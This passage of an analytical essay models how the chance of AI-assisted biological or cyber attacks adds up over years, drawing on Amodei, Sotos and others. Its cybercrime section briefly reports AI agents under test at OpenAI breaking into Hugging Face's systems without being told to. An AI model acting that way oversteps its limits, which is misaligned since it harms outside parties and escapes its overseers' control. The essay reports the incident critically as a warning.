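If every successful attack does the same amount of harm, expected harm is that amount multiplied by the expected number of successes. Shared uncertainty and differences between people don't change expected harm unless they change the expected number of successes. With 100,000 deaths per success and 0.12 expected successes a year, the expected toll is 12,000 deaths a year, whether the chance of any success is 11% or 1%. Learning that the chance was 1% would therefore be no reason to spend less on prevention.

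However, several attacks in one year may do more harm than the same attacks spread out, because hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories have limited capacity. Suppose each attack killed twice as many people in any year with more than five successful attacks. If successes were independent, more than five in a year would almost never happen, and the expected death toll would stay at 12,000. If they all depended on one system's safeguards, a failure of those safeguards would nearly always lead to more than five, and the expected death toll would be almost 24,000. Clustering also removes the chance to learn from the first attack before the next.

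For an attack that ends civilisation, clustering has the opposite effect. A second success adds nothing, so only the chance of at least one matters. If clustering cuts that chance from 11% to 1%, it cuts the expected loss by a factor of about eleven. The attack Amodei fears, with millions of deaths, falls somewhere between these cases. A second one would kill more people, but perhaps fewer than the first if countries had already closed their borders.

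## Whether attempts add up to near-certain success

Knowing this year's risk exactly would not be enough to tell whether a major attack is a matter of time, because that depends on how the risk changes in later years. According to *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford text on nuclear war, the right question is how likely a war is each year. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years and 10% over a hundred.

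Call the yearly risk h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on. People escape the first year with probability 1 − h₁, and the first two years with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). The chance of at least one success within n years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)...(1 − hₙ)

This formula holds even if attempts depend on one another, because each yearly risk is the chance of a success given none before.

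### Three paths from the same starting point

Suppose the risk in the first year is 1%, which is close to Righetti's estimate for an epidemic if AI helps attackers and companies add no safeguards. The table shows the chance of at least one success if that risk stays the same, or if it falls or grows by a tenth each year.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
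|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 6% | 8% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Grows by a tenth each year | 15% | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the risk of an attack stays constant, one is certain to happen eventually, though there is no date by which it must occur. Extreme old age seems to work the same way. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) found in *Is there a cap on longevity?* that the risk of death appears to level off at around age 109. In their analysis, any upper limit to human life lies well beyond the highest age on record, but with a steady risk of death, everyone still dies eventually.

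If a yearly risk of 1% falls by a tenth each year, the risks are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10%. The chance of at least one success can't exceed that sum, and the chance levels off at 9.5%. If the risk grows by a tenth each year, it reaches 6% in the twentieth year and would pass 100% in the fiftieth, so it can't keep growing at that pace.

The chance of ten years without a success is 94% if the risk falls, 90% if it stays the same and 85% if it grows, so nobody could tell from the early record which of these was happening.

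### When success is certain

Leaving aside a year in which the risk is itself 100%, a success is certain eventually only if the yearly risks, added up for ever, grow past every limit:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + ... = ∞

If the yearly risks h₁, h₂, ... have an infinite sum, an attack is certain to succeed eventually. Because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance of escaping n years is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than one half, so the chance of a success after that year is also below one half. The chance of getting through the finitely many years before it is above zero, so there is some chance that no attack ever succeeds.

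*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) gives a convenient way to measure a falling risk. If each year's risk is a fraction b of the year before, the risk over the entire future is about equal to that of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting risk. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, b is 0.9 and the total is about equal to ten years at 1%. An attack can still be likely if the risk falls more slowly. At a decline of only 1% a year, the total is about equal to a hundred years at 1%, which gives a 63% chance of a successful attack.

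The risk also has to keep falling towards zero. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that cutting the annual risk by a constant percentage each year keeps the eventual probability of war below 1, but that war becomes certain if the percentage cut shrinks at a constant rate. For example, if people cut a 1% annual risk by 10% in the first year, 9% in the next, 8.1% in the one after and so on, the risk would never fall below about 0.36% a year. The chance of a success would reach one half after about 180 years, compared with 69 years at a constant 1%, but it would still approach 100%.

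Any permanent source of risk, however small, has the same effect. Eubanks gives the example of a comet that might strike in any year. No number of backup copies on the same planet would protect against it. Published AI models can't be withdrawn, so they could be such a source if they remained useful to attackers.

### "Eventually" and "within a few years"

A success can be certain eventually but very unlikely over any period people care about. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so a success is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of at least one success is only 5% after a century and takes more than 10^29 years to reach 50%. For the first 12,000 years, a success is less likely on this path than on the one where the risk falls by a tenth each year, even though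 the total chance on that path never exceeds 9.5%.

Risk can also be high in the near term without ever adding up to near-certainty. If the risk were 20% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of a successful attack would never exceed 35%, but it would reach 32% within three years. Anyone deciding what to do now should worry much more about that path than about one that makes an attack certain only over an extremely long time.

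Amodei's "sooner or later" depends on the sum of the yearly risks over all future years, while his "few years of time" depends only on the first few. At a constant yearly risk of 1%, the chance of at least one successful attempt within five years is 4.9%. To support "sooner or later", he would need either a much higher yearly risk or a reason to think that the risk will not fall for many decades.

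### What could make the risk rise

Better models could make more people capable of an attack. Sotos gives a formula for how steady growth in their number shortens a civilisation's survival. If the survival time is y with a constant number, it becomes ln(1 + ry)/r when the number grows at rate r. Growth of 1% a year shortens a median survival time of 600 years to about 190.

Sotos also imagines how ordinary medical progress could have this effect. If hospitals employed a million people to engineer viruses for treating patients, each of them would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation to keep the accumulated risk to 1% over ten years. Sotos calls this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". But Righetti's appendix also uses a yearly rate of one in a billion for graduates who would even try to cause an epidemic, so such restraint may be less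 unusual than Sotos suggests.

Attackers can also learn from failure, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned from biological agents to sarin, but only if they stay free and understand what went wrong. An arrested lone attacker can't try again, and others can learn only from what becomes public about his attempt. AI could speed up this learning by explaining why an attempt failed.

Eubanks's distinction between two ways of surviving, "being many or being smart", helps explain why attackers may have an advantage. A species makes many varied copies of itself and can lose some of them. A civilisation is a single thing, so it has to foresee fatal dangers. Attackers are more like the species, because a hundred can fail and the next can learn from their failures, while a civilisation cannot learn from an attack that ends it.

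These pressures multiply, so if the number of attackers grew by 20% a year and each one's chance of success by 10%, the expected number of successes would grow by 32% a year. Defenders would have to cut the success rate by 24% every year to keep that number level, and by 32% to reduce it by a tenth each year.

### What could make it fall

Some defences are still so weak that large improvements should be possible. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no American federal rule required gene synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He cited a test in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening protects little if a customer can go to a company that doesn't screen, so most of the improvement would come from a rule that covers every company.

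Amodei also wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable AI models before release. In an Anthropic post of July 2026, he argues that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. If China does not take part, the least careful developer could keep the risk from falling.

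Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to expect a risk that rises and then falls. In their model of human extinction, A is the level of technology and x, between 0 and 1, is how freely society uses it. Consumption is A × x, and the yearly risk is proportional to:

A^α × x^β

Here β is larger than α, so restraint lowers the risk by more than an equal proportional advance in technology raises it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society uses it half as freely, consumption stays the same, but the risk halves because it is multiplied by 2 × ¼. Poor societies want the extra consumption, but as they grow richer they gain less from it and have more to lose, so they eventually choose more safety. If that preference is strong enough, the risk falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever.

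The model relies on a single planner who sets x for everybody. Nobody has that power over AI, and Amodei fears that companies will drop their safeguards to save money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result therefore shows what good policy could achieve, but gives little reason to expect such policy. They also acknowledge the criticism that writers who believe in a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

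The chance of at least one successful attack depends heavily on when the yearly risk starts to fall. If a 1% yearly risk grew by a tenth each year for ten years and then fell by a tenth each year, that chance would level off at 31%. If the growth lasted twenty years, it would level off at 68%, even though the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero in both cases.

### Whether defences catch up

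A natural objection to Sotos is that someone will develop a defence against any weapon well before centuries have passed. Sotos replies that there may be many possible attacks, each of which needs its own defence. If there were a million attacks and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be exposed for a million years.

That time is long but finite, so the end of civilisation is not strictly certain. But at a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving a million years would be about e^(−1,000), so the difference hardly matters in practice. The reply depends more on the assumption that a new kind of attack appears whenever defenders counter an old one.

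If a new kind of attack becomes possible every year and defenders take five years to counter each one, there will be five kinds on average that they can't yet counter. If defenders took six months, the average would be 0.5, and the risk would be a tenth as large. The risk would approach zero only if defenders kept getting faster, new kinds of attack became rarer or one defence worked against many kinds. Amodei lists several defences that might work against many kinds, including cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, which do not require anyone to know which disease is coming. If they work, Sotos's argument is much weaker.

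Sotos also points out that inventing a defence is not enough. Unless people were vaccinated beforehand, they would have to detect the disease, identify it, test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease took hold. Governments would also have to make the right decisions in time. Some defences may be impossible in principle, and an attack that killed few people could still end a civilisation if it disrupted essential services. He presents these points as speculative, but the practical difficulties are hard to dispute after COVID-19.

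Amodei reaches a similar conclusion about biology. In the July post, he worries about a "strong attacker-defender asymmetry", in which capable models could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defence takes years, even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A disease that spread as fast as the omicron variant would have done most of its damage by the end of such a programme.

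This asymmetry applies once a disease is spreading. Screening, police work and safeguards on AI models can lower the yearly risk by stopping attacks before they start. The risk could therefore fall even if Amodei is right to be pessimistic about vaccines, and his pessimism explains why he relies mainly on prevention.

### Warnings before a major attack

Most attempts would fail, and a failed attempt could alert defenders. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the authorities notice a failed one. Each attempt then ends in a success, with probability s, a noticed failure, with probability (1 − s)d, or an unnoticed failure. Since unnoticed failures change nothing, the chance that a success comes before any warning is:

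s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average failures before the first success | Chance of no warning if defenders notice 1 failure in 10 | Chance of no warning if they notice 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 91% | 99% |

The multiplication argument assumes that the danger comes from many people who each have a tiny chance of success. If so, their failures should give the world plenty of warning. At 1,200 attempts a year, defenders who noticed one failure in ten would see about 120 a year. The database Righetti cites records about 19 attempts a year to obtain any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Either far fewer people try today or defenders miss nearly all the attempts.

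An attack without warning is more likely to come from someone skilled. AI could also make warnings rarer by raising the success rate. Raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would cut the average number of failures before the first success from about 10,000 to 99, leaving defenders far fewer chances to learn.

Warnings help only if people act on them, and the record so far is mixed. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the United States still had no compulsory screening of gene synthesis when Amodei was writing, almost six years after the pandemic began. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that the heads of those companies' AI businesses signed a public letter in June asking Congress for more safeguards against biological weapons. It is encouraging that they did this before any known biological attack with AI's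 help, but getting Congress to adopt the safeguards is much harder than signing a letter.

Some attacks would succeed without being catastrophic. At 0.12 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one success within thirty years is 97%. If only one success in a hundred killed millions of people, the chance of an attack on that scale over the same period would be 3.5%.

A limited attack could also change the chance of a catastrophic one, an effect Sotos says his model ignores. Suppose limited attacks average 0.09 a year and catastrophic ones 0.01 a year. The next table shows how the first limited attack might affect the chance of a catastrophe within a century.

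| Effect of the first limited attack | Chance of a catastrophic attack within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles the rate of catastrophic attacks, for example through imitation | 85% |
| No effect | 63% |
| Cuts the rate by 90% for good | 18% |
| Makes catastrophic attacks impossible | 10% |

Even a perfect response leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, because one in ten first attacks would be catastrophic. The results also assume that the response lasts. If governments relaxed after a few quiet years, the rate would rise and the risk would accumulate again.

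### The comparison with cybercrime

Cybercriminals make so many attempts that at least one success a year is already certain. The important questions are how much damage the successful attacks do and whether defenders keep up. According to Amodei's January essay, attackers have already used AI to lead large-scale cyberattacks, including for state-sponsored espionage, and he expects AI to become the main way to carry them out. He worries less about these than about biological attacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and he sees some hope that defenders could keep pace, or even pull ahead, if they invest enough.

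An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly computer defenders can work. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In a letter to President Trump ten days later, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories wrote that they "could not have asked for a clearer warning shot".

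No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is not evidence about how many people have destructive intent. It does show that defenders can find and trace a cyberattack within days, although they did not prevent this one. A company can then send a software fix to all its customers almost at once, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time.

Attackers can use the same AI to look for new weaknesses, so faster repairs do not guarantee that defenders win. Many technology companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. In the Anthropic post, Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and that rigorous tests before release should settle the question. His hope for cyber defence in January also depended on investment, so the two positions are consistent.

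Frequent attacks also let defenders measure what works. A bank that faces a thousand attempts a week can find out within weeks whether a new defence has halved the number that succeed. But if biological attacks succeeded once every ten years on average, a defence that halved that rate would raise the chance of twenty years without a success only from 14% to 37%. A government could pay for that defence for decades without learning whether it worked.
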